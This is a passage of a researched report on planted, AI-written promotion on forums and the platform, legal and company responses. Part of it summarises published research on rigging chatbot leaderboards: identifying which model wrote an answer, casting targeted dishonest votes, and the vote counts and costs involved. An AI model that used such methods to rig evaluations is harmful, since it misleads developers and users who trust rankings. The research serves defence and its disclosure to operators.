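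The restriction affects all members with honest questions, which may get less attention in a crowded thread. A further reason the moderators accepted this was that teenagers were asking about compounds to make them taller while vendors were promoting unregulated products. According to TechSpot, one moderator asked how the forum could "prevent actual physical harm". The risk of physical harm makes the restriction easier to justify on a health forum than on one about kitchen appliances.

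Nobody has published figures on whether the restriction worked. Koebler reported on it about a week after it began, too early to measure an effect. Researchers could count mentions of the same brands before and after May, both in r/Biohackers and in neighbouring subreddits, since promoters may have moved. The restriction does not remove older threads, and OtterlyAI's experiment showed that chatbots can keep citing threads for weeks after Reddit bans them.

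### The Hacker News rule

Hacker News moderators were already telling users not to post generated comments before they added the rule to the site's guidelines. In December 2025, the user embedding-shape asked on *Ask HN* whether the guidelines should forbid replies that merely repeat a chatbot's answer. tptacek replied that such comments already broke the rules, because the moderators' past decisions work like case law, and argued that nobody reads a long list of rules and that people quibble over any exact wording. Members were also already accusing one another of using AI, even over comments that were clearly human. embedding-shape objected that newcomers can't know an unwritten rule until they break it.

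In March 2026 the moderators added a rule against AI-generated and AI-edited comments. dang, one of the moderators, explained that they included editing to protect people who use ChatGPT to fix their grammar and don't realise how badly others will react. This applies especially to people who worry about their English and to some disabled users. The moderators had seen many such people attacked.

The reasoning is understandable, but the rule asks the people under attack to change their behaviour. Someone with weak English must now either post with mistakes or break the rule. Another user, edanm, called AI editing especially valuable for non-native speakers and asked whether the rule covers using a chatbot to find a synonym. The user BeetleB pointed out that readers don't notice harmless corrections, so comments that obviously come from a chatbot may be a small minority of those written with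 a chatbot's help.

dang replied to the criticism that the moderators leave rules imprecise on purpose and apply this one "cautiously and with care". One user who had been close to such a case thanked them for their care. That is encouraging, but it is only one case, and dang gave no figures for removals or mistakes. Repeating the February em-dash count would show whether new accounts still use so many more of the symbols, although a drop could also mean that chatbots had changed their style.

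The best evidence on the effects of an AI ban comes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Lloyd and colleagues cite a study which found that the number and quality of questions and answers there fell after a ban on generative AI. Other studies they cite found that ChatGPT's release alone reduced the number of questions, so the two effects may be hard to separate. Hacker News is also more conversational, so it may depend less on quick factual answers.

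The rule does not cover paid shills who write their own comments. Tptacek describes another, unwritten Hacker News norm against people promoting their own product in a thread where someone else is presenting a project. That norm applies whether a person or an AI wrote the comment.

### Ban lists shared between subreddits

A spammer banned from one subreddit can move to another, so volunteers have built tools that share bans. BotDefense did this until 2023, when Reddit changed its terms for outside programs that collect its data. In the closing announcement, dequeued wrote that the team could no longer do the job effectively. When it closed, BotDefense covered 3,650 subreddits and was lifting about four bans a month on appeal. That is a small number for so many forums, but it leaves out anyone who gave up or opened a new account instead of appealing successfully.

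Bot Bouncer is a successor whose code is public. Moderators report suspected accounts to a central subreddit, r/BotBouncer, where a mix of software and volunteers decides whether each one is a bot. If an account listed as a bot posts in a participating subreddit, the tool removes the post and bans the account. It also bans newly listed accounts from participating subreddits where they posted in the previous week. Moderators can have the tool report or hold posts instead, so they can check its accuracy before letting it ban accounts.

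Bots should be more common among reported accounts, so Bot Bouncer's decisions about them should be more precise than a search of all accounts. The project publishes no error rates, but as an illustration, suppose it caught 90% of bots and wrongly flagged 1% of people. About 99% of its flags would be right if half of the accounts it checked were bots, compared with 65% if 2% were. Bot Bouncer also watches accounts that nobody has reported, and all subreddits now run the detection code, according to its change history for spring 2026. Bots are probably rarer among unreported accounts, so a larger share of the flags there will be wrong.

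A mistake on r/BotBouncer's list can shut a person out of several subreddits at once. A moderator who lifts the ban restores access only to their own subreddit. To correct the list, the user or a moderator has to appeal to r/BotBouncer, and a successful appeal lifts the ban automatically. Moderators can also exempt trusted members in advance.

The tool covers language-model bots that collect karma and certain accounts that engage in fake promotion, but it excludes anyone who promotes a product "in a human manner". It might therefore catch the automated accounts of a service such as ReplyGuy but would not cover most paid human shills. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* describes Reddit's own plan to verify that suspicious accounts belong to people, which would not expose those shills either.

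Reddit is again restricting outside access to its data. It stopped accepting new requests on 31 October 2026 and will end the remaining public access in March 2027, according to Releasebot. Bot Bouncer already runs on Reddit's Developer Platform, but maintainers of other detection bots will need to move them there so that moderators can keep using them.

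## What platforms and regulators do

Moderators judge a comment mostly from what any reader can see. The company that runs the forum also has records of how each account registered, connects and votes. These records can link two accounts that praise the same kettle in different subreddits, even if the comments are worded differently, but they don't show whether anyone paid for the praise. Once regulators have identified the business involved, they can demand its contracts and payment records.

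### What a platform can see

In *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals*, lyra (2026), a volunteer moderator, describes a 2021 fault that exposed some of Reddit's internal records. Lyra's phone app normally attributed Reddit's own removals to "Auto", but for about an hour it displayed the internal reasons instead. These included a spam score, the account's age (0.06 days, or about an hour and a half, in one case), its karma and the number of reports against it. They also included the internet provider, the email provider, the browser and technical details of the connection.

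The notes are five years old, and they show the account information available to the filter but not how much weight each item had. They suggest that factors such as an account's age or connection may have led Reddit's filters to hide 21 of the researchers' accounts in the r/changemyview experiment.

Unusually fast posting can also make Reddit suspect automation, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. A person needs several minutes to type 200 words, while a script can post them at once. But someone who pastes in a comment drafted in another program looks just as fast.

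Votes may be the most useful record that moderators lack, because members see only a comment's total score. Suppose ten accounts never reply to one another but all upvote the same twelve comments about one kettle within minutes of their appearing. A moderator would see only twelve comments with high scores, while Reddit could see that the same ten accounts upvoted each one. The search for coordination networks can use votes as well as links or phrases. It produces similar false alarms, since ten fans of one brand may vote alike, and students in one hall of residence may share a network address.

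Reddit's privacy setting for hiding an account's history hampers volunteers, but the company's automated systems work whether or not that history is visible, according to PPC Land (2026).

### Labels for bots and checks for humans

On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a plan for distinguishing people from automated accounts, under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Reddit would label permitted bots, keep removing harmful ones, check suspicious accounts and make it easier for members to report suspected bots (PPC Land, 2026).

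Reddit's labels have appeared on account profiles since 31 March. Help Net Security reports that programs built on Reddit's Developer Platform carry the label "Developer Platform App", and other automated accounts that developers register or Reddit identifies carry "App". Promoters who run automated accounts in secret have no reason to register them, so the labels mainly identify bots that were not pretending to be people. A moderator who writes every comment by hand but uses a script for routine chores might also receive a label, so Reddit encourages people to keep a separate account for automation.

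Reddit also said that it removes about 100,000 accounts a day, often before anyone sees their posts. PPC Land noted that this figure describes a long-standing operation and not an increase, although several reports treated it as part of a crackdown. That is about 36 million accounts a year, which suggests that most are mass registrations rather than accounts prepared over months. The count includes replacement accounts, so an operator who registers a thousand of them every day adds a thousand to each day's total.

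Reddit's human checks apply only to accounts that show signs of automation, and Huffman called them rare. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the checks would at first rely on Face ID and passkeys. A passkey is a login credential on a phone or computer, which the owner unlocks with a fingerprint, a face scan or a code. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes Huffman as saying that Reddit aims to confirm that there is "a person behind the account, not who that person is".

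This protects anonymity, but one person could pass the passkey check for two accounts. Reddit was also considering World ID, which confirms that someone is a distinct individual without recording a name. This could limit how many accounts one person runs, although a promoter could still hire other people to run more. Huffman's least preferred option was government ID, which Reddit would use only where the law requires it, as in the United Kingdom and Australia.

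None of these checks would stop a person who posts AI-written text for pay. If an agency gave a freelancer ten chatbot-written kettle recommendations a day, the freelancer could log in, paste them into different threads and touch the fingerprint sensor if Reddit asked. The check would correctly find that a human runs the account. Huffman had described this limit before the announcement. In Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem*, he explains that such methods require someone to touch or look at something, which "just proves there's a person there".

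Reddit's sitewide policy also allows the freelancer to write with AI. Huffman called writing with AI "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)" and left each community to set its own rules. The sitewide policy therefore doesn't penalize honest users who ask a chatbot to correct a comment. The planted recommendations still break Reddit's rules against inauthentic content, but checking that a human runs the account doesn't detect that violation.

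The checks make a fully automated network more expensive to run. If each check takes a minute, an operator can get 100 suspicious accounts through in under two hours. The extra work could ruin a seller whose new accounts cost nine cents each but would hardly matter to an agency that charges $2,500 a month.

Members worried more about wrong accusations. One had lost an Instagram account after Instagram's systems mistook her for a bot, and she couldn't get it back even by sending in videos of herself. Others feared that people would report opponents as bots to force them through the checks, since Reddit planned to use informal accusations in comments as a signal. PPC Land notes that Huffman did not detail any safeguards against this. The blog post *On Being Officially Classed as a Robot* describes how Reddit mistakenly banned the blogger's account as a robot. The blogger, who had years of posts,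 then had to replace links to old Reddit posts with archived copies. This is a single case, so it doesn't establish how often such mistakes happen.

### Language models against disguised marketing

On 6 July 2026 Reddit announced that it was using large language models against "highly subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behaviour and artificial hype". It also looks for warning signs when someone creates an account. *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, links these measures to brands that plant posts in the hope that chatbots will repeat them.

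Reddit did not publish how its models work. A language model can detect that two comments contain the same story in different words, which older filters for repeated text miss. Honest customers also tell similar stories, so how accurate the system is depends on whether it analyses login and voting data along with the wording.

Reddit's published figures measure different things, and three of them predate the July announcement. Huffman gave the number of removed accounts on 25 March and the numbers for spam views and votes on 16 June.

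| Reddit's figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| About 100,000 accounts a day | Bot and spam accounts that Reddit removes, on average | How many people ran them |
| About 25,000 posts and comments a day | Items that automated systems caught in the first quarter of 2026 | How many were disguised marketing rather than ordinary spam |
| Up to 23 million spam views a day | Views that blocked content would otherwise have received | How Reddit estimates views that never took place |
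| Nearly 2 million votes a day | Votes from inauthentic accounts that Reddit subtracted from the scores | How many promoted a product, and how many fake votes remain |
| 20% less exposure to spam | Users' contact with spam in the first quarter of 2026, against an earlier period | How much spam Reddit never recognised |

News reports disagree about which earlier period the fall is measured against. The Star and Social Media Today compare the quarter with a year before, while Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) compares it with the previous three months. The Star's version is more likely, since it specifies the same quarter of the previous year. Either way, the quarter ended six days after Huffman announced the labels and human checks, so the fall is almost no evidence of whether they work.

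The fall in exposure also depends on what Reddit recognises as spam. Suppose that in one quarter users saw 1,000 spam posts that Reddit later identified and 500 planted posts that it missed. A year later, they saw 800 identified posts and 1,000 missed ones. Measured exposure would have fallen by 20%, although the total number of unwanted posts users saw had risen from 1,500 to 1,800.

Removal counts also don't show how much a platform misses. If Reddit catches 25,000 items a day, its true positive rate could be 83% if there were 30,000 to catch, or 8% if there were 300,000. Reddit attributed the growth in the spam it caught to better tools, while Social Media Today interpreted it as a rise in fake activity, and removal counts alone can't show which explanation is right. Reddit could estimate what it misses by drawing a random sample of posts that passed its filters and having staff with full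 access to logins and votes investigate the accounts behind them.

The reports also differ on what Reddit reduced by more than 40%. Social Media Today reports that it was false positives, and Engadget that it was users' exposure to harmful content. Even if both are right, a 40% reduction means little without the starting rate. It could take wrong removals from 10% to 6%, or from 1% to 0.6%.

The company still relies heavily on volunteers, who made more than 52% of post and comment removals in the second half of 2025. That share covers every kind of rule-breaking, including off-topic posts, so it doesn't measure how much hidden promotion they find.

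Bloomberg's report describes ReachLLM, Shanzila Ahmed's start-up, which works to get brands into chatbot answers, partly through Reddit posts. ChatGPT cited some of these posts within a day. Ahmed said Reddit had since removed some of them and that the agency would keep publishing replacements. Reddit's enforcement is evidently reaching commercial campaigns, although Ahmed's account doesn't include the fraction of posts that survived. Ahmed also said some customers had gained citations through subreddits they created and moderated themselves. These subreddits have no independent volunteer moderators, so only Reddit can intervene, as it did with OtterlyAI's four subreddits.

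Other platforms act on AI wording. LinkedIn introduced a "seems like AI slop" button in July 2026, after blocking billions of automated comment attempts within a few months (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). The button collects readers' impressions, and the LinkedIn users in the experiment by Joos and colleagues judged correctly only 49% of the time. Reports from the button may still help find posts that annoy people, even if they don't reliably show who wrote them.

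In October, Reddit announced plans to make people log in before they can browse. Huffman's main reasons were automated traffic and unauthorised copying of Reddit's content, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). A login gives the company more information about who reads what. It also makes it harder for outsiders to check a suspicious thread or collect comments for a study, while Reddit is closing its remaining public access to data.

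### The Digg shutdown

Digg, a site where members submit links and vote on them, was one of Reddit's main rivals in the 2000s. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought back the brand in 2025, and a rebuilt version opened in public beta on 14 January 2026. TechSpot (2026) reports that it shut down on 14 March.

Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed bots first. Spammers seeking better search rankings arrived soon after the launch, drawn by what remained of the brand's reputation. The company banned thousands of accounts and used standard tools and outside services, but could not ensure that votes and comments came from real people. Votes decide what Digg displays, so members had no reason to trust its front page.

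A young site is especially vulnerable to coordinated bots. If 20,000 bots joined Reddit, they would make up fewer than one in 6,000 of its daily users. If they joined a site with 20,000 real members, they would make up half of its membership. A new site also gets few honest votes, so a small group of bots could outvote its real members.

Mezzell also gave a reason that had little to do with bots. Digg had underestimated how strongly people stay on the sites everyone else already uses, and it was competing with Reddit after years of near absence. Bots may have worsened a bad start rather than caused the failure. The company had an interest in stressing them, since a flood of AI agents is a more flattering explanation than a lack of visitors. The number of bans doesn't show what share of the activity was fake, because that also depends on how many real people had joined.

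Digg laid off an undisclosed number of employees but kept a smaller team to build another version with a different approach to bots. Rose was to return full time. In March the company expected to relaunch within weeks.

### Planted comments and the law

Consumer law prohibits businesses from misleading people about who is recommending their products, mostly regardless of whether a language model wrote the comment. It therefore deals with hidden commercial interests more directly than any of the platforms' tools do.

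In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Its *Endorsement Guides*, last revised in 2023, explain how it applies that ban to recommendations. Endorsers must clearly disclose any connection to the seller that readers would not expect and that could affect how much they trust the endorsement. In one example, an employee of a company that makes music players promotes its product on an online message board for music enthusiasts, and the guides say she should disclose her job. Advertising agencies can be liable along with their clients. The guides are not binding rules, so the FTC still has to prove in each case that the conduct was deceptive.

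The FTC's *Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, in force since 21 October 2024, bans businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews or testimonials by customers who don't exist, who never used the product or whose experience the text misrepresents. A review by an invented customer is therefore illegal whether an AI or an employee writes it. The agency can seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation.

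A forum comment may not count as a "review" under this rule, because the definition requires a site that exists at least partly to collect and display evaluations, which fits Amazon better than a cooking forum. A "testimonial" is a promotional message that readers are likely to take for a customer's experience, wherever it appears, and the invented kettle owner's comment on Reddit fits that definition more easily. The ban on paying for praise covers only reviews, so a company that pays a real customer to praise its kettle on a forum might escape it, although hiding the payment could still be deceptive under the guides.

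The British law is broader. Since 6 April 2025, the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* has banned fake reviews and reviews that conceal a payment or other incentive. Its definition of a review isn't limited to a particular kind of site. The Act also bans traders from posing as consumers, and it requires those who publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fake ones. This last duty might apply to a subreddit devoted to product recommendations, but the case is weaker for a forum where products come up only occasionally. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

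The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* has long banned traders from falsely presenting themselves as consumers. Since May 2022 it has also banned false reviews and "social endorsements", and the amending directive names "likes" on social media as an example. Member states write these bans into national law and enforce them.

| Case | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
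|---|---|---|---|
| An agency invents a satisfied customer | Banned as a fake testimonial | Banned as a fake review and as posing as a consumer | Banned as a false endorsement and as posing as a consumer |
| An employee praises the employer's product for the company and hides the job | Deceptive under the guides; the 2024 rule also covers managers | Banned if the employee poses as a consumer | Banned if the employee poses as a consumer |
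| A real customer hides a payment for praise | Deceptive under the guides | Banned as a review with a hidden incentive | Can be a misleading omission |
| A company buys upvotes | The 2024 rule bans buying fake signs of influence, and votes may count | Can be a misleading practice | Banned if the votes are false endorsements |
| An unpaid customer has a chatbot polish a comment | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
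| Researchers with nothing to sell run fake accounts | Outside these rules | Outside these rules | Outside these rules |

The clearest penalty for promotion on forums came in 2013, when Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission fined Samsung's local subsidiary NT$10 million, then about US$340,000. The company's hired writers and staff had posed as ordinary users in online discussions to praise Samsung and criticise its rival HTC. The case meets the definition of coordinated promotion, although people rather than AI wrote the comments.

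American and British cases have mostly concerned shops, review sites and sellers of fake engagement. In 2019 the FTC accused the cosmetics company Sunday Riley of having managers and staff review its products on Sephora's website using fake accounts. A whistleblower had already posted an internal email about the reviews on Reddit. The settlement involved no payment, which is one reason the later rule matters. The FTC also settled that year with Devumi, which sold fake followers, views and likes. In Britain, the CMA found in 2016 that the marketing firm Total SEO had written more than 800 fake reviews for 86 small businesses, and the firm agreed to stop and remove them.

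These cases depended on documents or on a known company, and a planted comment from an anonymous account gives a regulator neither. GreenFlux Blog could not tell whether UI Bakery, a contractor or a junior employee had ordered the posts about its tool. An investigator with legal powers could request the company's marketing invoices and Reddit's login records, but would first need a reason to open a case over a handful of posts.

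Regulators have been less willing to pursue the makers of the software. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, a writing assistant that could produce detailed reviews from very little input, and barred it from offering that service. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025, saying that its complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. That month it also warned ten companies about possible breaches of the 2024 rule. American enforcement therefore targets businesses that use fake praise, regardless of the tool used to write it.

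## How planted praise weakens the feedback that AI companies use

Consumer law treats planted comments as a way of deceiving shoppers. They are also a problem for companies that make chatbots and coding tools, because these companies read forums to learn how well their products work. Planted praise makes this feedback less accurate, and suspicion of planted praise can lead people to ignore true reports.

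### What AI companies learn from forums

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT without notice, including GPT-4o. The next day, Altman and other staff answered questions on Reddit, where the most common theme was users wanting GPT-4o back, according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Altman replied that Plus subscribers would get the model back and that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it" (quoted in Willison 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Four days later, all paying users had GPT-4o again.

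In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, partly because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company also said that the complaints from a subset of paying users had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in February that users had protested again.

The protest is consistent with only 0.1% of users choosing GPT-4o. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of that is 700,000 people, enough to fill a forum with complaints. The figure may also understate demand. OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying customers, so if the figure counted all users, most of them could not have chosen GPT-4o.

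OpenAI learned from the posts that people missed the model, but it used its private usage data to decide how long to keep the model. Planted accounts could have made the August protest look bigger, but they would have needed paid subscriptions to affect the usage figure.

Anthropic has relied on public complaints to find faults. In August and early September 2025, users said that Claude's answers had got worse, and the company eventually traced the problem to three bugs. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different purpose, and it affected 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

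Anthropic's tests "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", according to a postmortem quoted in Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for the "detailed community reports" that helped it isolate the bugs. But it was slow to act on them. Complaints jumped on 29 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers. According to a condensed copy of the postmortem, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company had no clear way to connect online complaints with its recent changes.

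Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, to make the tool faster.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so Claude seemed forgetful.
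- On 16 April it added an instruction to be brief, which lowered the score on one test by 3%.

Neither staff use nor Anthropic's tests at first reproduced the problems that Claude Code users reported, and the company found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". Anthropic also had a commercial reason to take them seriously, since Fortune (2026) attributes much of the company's recent success to developers' loyalty.

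Anthropic credited people who had used the tool's feedback command or posted "specific, reproducible examples online" for the fixes. A reproducible example is useful whoever posts it. If a rival's employee posed as a customer and described how to make Claude Code forget its task, Anthropic could still use the description to find the bug. A comment such as "Codex is miles ahead now" gives an engineer nothing to test, so its value depends on whether the writer is a real user with that experience. Planted posts therefore do the most damage to feedback based on general impressions, which companies also need when deciding how warm a chatbot should sound.

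### The Codex episode

In early September 2025, many posts in r/ClaudeCode were about switching to Codex, according to heise's *Sam Altman*. On 8 September, Altman linked to one such thread and suggested several reasons why it felt fake, ending his list with "a bunch more", as quoted by Lake.

| Altman's explanation | Who would have written the posts | Would the praise be sincere? |
|---|---|---|
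| Real people have picked up chatbots' phrasing | Real users | Yes |
| People who spend a lot of time online drift together in their opinions | Real users | Yes, but they copy one another |
| Hype swings between "it's so over" and "we're so back" | Real users | Yes, but exaggerated |
| Platforms push for engagement, and some creators earn money from it | Real people seeking attention or income | Partly |
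| Other companies have astroturfed OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated |
| Probably some bots | Automated accounts | No |

Altman mentioned astroturfing as the reason he was "extra sensitive" to the possibility, not as an explanation of this thread. He named no company and gave no evidence. It is also unclear what he meant by "astroturfed us". Heise took it to mean that outside firms had promoted OpenAI with such posts, but the phrase more naturally means that rivals had posted against the company. Planted criticism of that kind could not explain a thread full of praise for Codex.

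Claude Code users had a good reason to switch to Codex at the time. The bug affecting Sonnet 4 was at its worst between 29 August and 4 September, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic confirmed the faults in its incident log on the evening of 8 September, US time, the same day as Altman's post. Willison (2025) noted that the faults unfortunately coincided with the release of GPT-5, the first rival in over a year that Willison found truly competitive with Claude for writing code. Disappointed customers were likely to try Codex and report on it in the forum where they already discussed coding tools.

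This does not rule out planted posts, since a promoter might also choose to post when a rival is in trouble. But Altman, Lake and heise did not identify a payment, a hidden employer or a shared operator behind any of the accounts. Altman relied on his impression of the wording and the uniformity of opinion, both of which honest users can produce.

Some of the people involved had access to better evidence. Moderators of r/ClaudeCode could have checked whether the accounts had discussed Claude Code before they praised Codex. Reddit could have compared the accounts' logins and votes, and OpenAI could have searched its own records for customers who had asked ChatGPT to write such posts. Altman did not mention any such check.

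Altman had private evidence that Codex was growing strongly. That made the praise plausible but could not show who had written it, because a product can gain real customers while someone also plants posts about it. OpenAI kept using Reddit. Nine days after Altman's post, the Codex team held a question session there, as OpenAI (2025) had announced, shortly after releasing a new coding model.

### How planted posts shift the average

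Suppose a company counts how many forum posts praise its product. If g is the share of genuine posts that praise it and p is the share of all posts that are planted praise, then:

observed share of praise = (1 − p) × g + p

If 40% of genuine posts praise a product and a fifth of all posts are planted praise, the observed share is 0.8 × 40% + 20% = 52%, so the product appears to have majority support. In a forum with 100 genuine posts, this takes 25 planted ones, which would cost $5 at the 20 cents a comment that one seller charged.

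A rival could plant criticism instead, in which case the last term of the formula disappears.

| Share of all posts that are planted | Observed praise if the planted posts are praise | Observed praise if the planted posts are criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 5% | 43% | 38% |
| 10% | 46% | 36% |
| 20% | 52% | 32% |
| 50% | 70% | 20% |

Collecting more posts does not remove the error from planted praise. With 100 posts, an observed share of 52% has a random error of about 5 percentage points either way, and with 10,000 posts the random error falls to half a point. The 12 points that planted praise adds stay the same, so a larger sample can make a wrong figure look more reliable.

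A small share of planted posts can also reverse a comparison. If 45% of genuine posts praise one coding tool and 40% praise another, the second tool will appear more popular once planted praise makes up more than about 8% of the posts about it.

If a company knew p, the share of posts that are planted, it could calculate the share of genuine posts that are positive as (observed positive share − p) ÷ (1 − p). But p is unknown. If it could be anything from 0 to 20%, an observed share of 52% is consistent with a genuine share of 40 to 52%. Deleting posts that a text detector flags would not solve the problem, because AI-written posts and planted posts are not the same.

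The calculation assumes that genuine posters represent all users and form their opinions independently, which is rarely true on a forum. Statisticians describe the effect of shared opinions with an effective sample size:

effective number of posts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of posts and r is the correlation between any two posters' opinions. With 100 posts and a modest correlation of 0.1, the result is about nine. If Altman was right that heavy internet users' opinions drift together, 100 honest posts about Codex might contain no more information than nine independent ones. Forum praise is therefore a rough guide to users' opinions even when none of it is planted.

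### When people stop believing real reports

Suspicion of planted posts can do harm even when there are none. For example, a developer might think there is a 10% chance that a coding tool has a new fault, then read a series of complaints that the tool has got worse. Such a series would appear 90% of the time if there was a fault and 10% of the time if there was none, because some people always complain. The complaints should raise the developer's estimate to 50%.

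Suppose the developer also believes there is a 30% chance that a rival has arranged a series of complaints, whether or not the tool has a fault. The chance of seeing the complaints is then 93% with a fault and 37% without one, so the developer's estimate of the chance of a fault rises only to about 22%. If no rival was involved, the developer has needlessly discounted good evidence.

Altman's post about Codex is a documented example of someone discounting praise in this way. OpenAI avoided drawing the wrong conclusion about its own product because it had the growth figures. A reader who made the same assumption without those figures might have dismissed the thread, even though it appeared just after a serious fault in Claude.

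In both Anthropic episodes, the complaints were right and the company's own tests were wrong or missed the problem. Anyone who dismissed the complaints as a rival's campaign would have kept using a faulty tool for longer. Some people plausibly did, given how readily forum members accuse one another of being bots, but nobody has counted them.

### Vote rigging on model leaderboards

Forum posts are not the only public feedback that companies watch. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and only then sees the models' names. The site turns the votes into ratings, so that:

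chance that model A beats model B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A high rank is good advertising, and a modest number of dishonest votes could change the order of neighbouring models because their ratings can be very close. A lead of 20 points means voters prefer the higher-rated model only 53% of the time.

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested how many votes it would take to manipulate a leaderboard. The team, from Google and four universities, worked offline with about 1.7 million real votes and added none to the live site. They first showed that software could identify, with more than 95% accuracy, which model had written an answer, which defeats the models' anonymity. They then simulated an attacker who voted only when the chosen model appeared.

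| Model promoted | Change in rank | Dishonest votes needed | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama-13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The last column suggests that the attack is harder than the paper's headline figure of about a thousand votes implies. Any one model appears in only about one comparison in 65, so the attacker has to make many requests to cast each useful vote, and the operator could detect those requests.

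Other researchers found more efficient attacks. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that the rating formula connects all the models, so a vote between two models can help a third. In their simulations, 20,000 rigged votes raised models that started around 92nd place by about ten places, but by only about four when the attacker voted only in comparisons that included the promoted model. *InterPol* (2026) estimates that lifting OpenAI's o3 from fifth to first would take 45,800 requests if the attacker voted only for o3, and 22,200 if they also voted against the models above it.

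Leaderboards with fewer votes are easier to manipulate. *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026) concludes that manipulation is feasible on LMArena's smaller boards, such as those for code and search, which have about 100,000 votes. The main text board has more than five million, so an attacker would need many more dishonest votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which models ranked highest. The researchers searched for the most influential votes to remove, and losing the same number at random would usually matter much less. Their result shows that the margins at the top can be thin, but it isn't evidence that anyone has exploited them.

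Chatbot Arena's operators told Huang and colleagues that they were "not aware of any attempts" to manipulate the leaderboard. Both teams had warned the operators in 2024, months before publishing. The site already blocked bots, limited how often each user could vote and looked for suspicious voting patterns, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHA puzzles meant to stop automated visitors.

Such defences can make an attack much more expensive. Huang and colleagues estimate that attacking an undefended site would cost about $440, nearly all of it for the software that recognises models. If the site ignored repeated requests, each new request would cost the attacker about $2.20, or roughly $450,000 for the 206,000 requests in the table. They admit that no defence would stop a rich attacker who hired many real people to vote, and Reddit's checks for human users wouldn't either.

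Min and colleagues were less confident in the defences. Suspending accounts that kept giving the same neutral answer removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack, but detection became much less reliable when the simulated attacker voted more like an ordinary user. Discarding votes that contradicted clear past results still left the strongest attacks with gains of about six places.

The operators' statement from January 2025 describes only what they had noticed, and a careful attacker would be hard to notice. The simulations show that rigging is possible under certain assumptions, but they don't show that anyone has done it. The motive may have grown since then. Castle, a security company, points out that people can now bet on which AI company will lead a public leaderboard, so a gambler might also want to rig one. Castle's example is plausible but doesn't document an actual case.

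Leaderboards are still easier to protect than forums because the operator has a record of every vote and request, and honest voters don't know which model they are judging. In a forum thread about Codex, the product's name is in the title, and readers see only the posts and their scores.

### What private data can check

The strongest reason to doubt that planted praise matters much to AI companies is that they have better information than forum posts. Altman cited growth figures when he judged the Codex thread, and OpenAI relied on daily usage to decide when to retire GPT-4o. To fake a loyal customer base, a promoter would need to pay for real accounts for months.

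Each kind of private data answers some questions better than others.

| Private data | What it can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use of a model | Whether many people really choose it | Why they choose it, and whether others had the option |
| Retention, the share of customers who stay | Whether enthusiasm lasts | A new fault, since customers may take weeks to leave |
| Tests on fixed tasks | Whether quality has fallen on those tasks | Faults that the tests don't cover, as happened with Claude |
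| Feedback sent from inside the product | Whether the complaint comes from an account that used it | Users who complain only in public or not at all |

Usage data can even be misleading. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default level of reasoning, it told users how to change the setting, but most kept the default. The company might have concluded from this that they were satisfied. Since most people leave default settings alone, though, keeping the default revealed little about their preferences. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April because users said they would rather have the more intelligent setting by default and choose the faster one for simple tasks.

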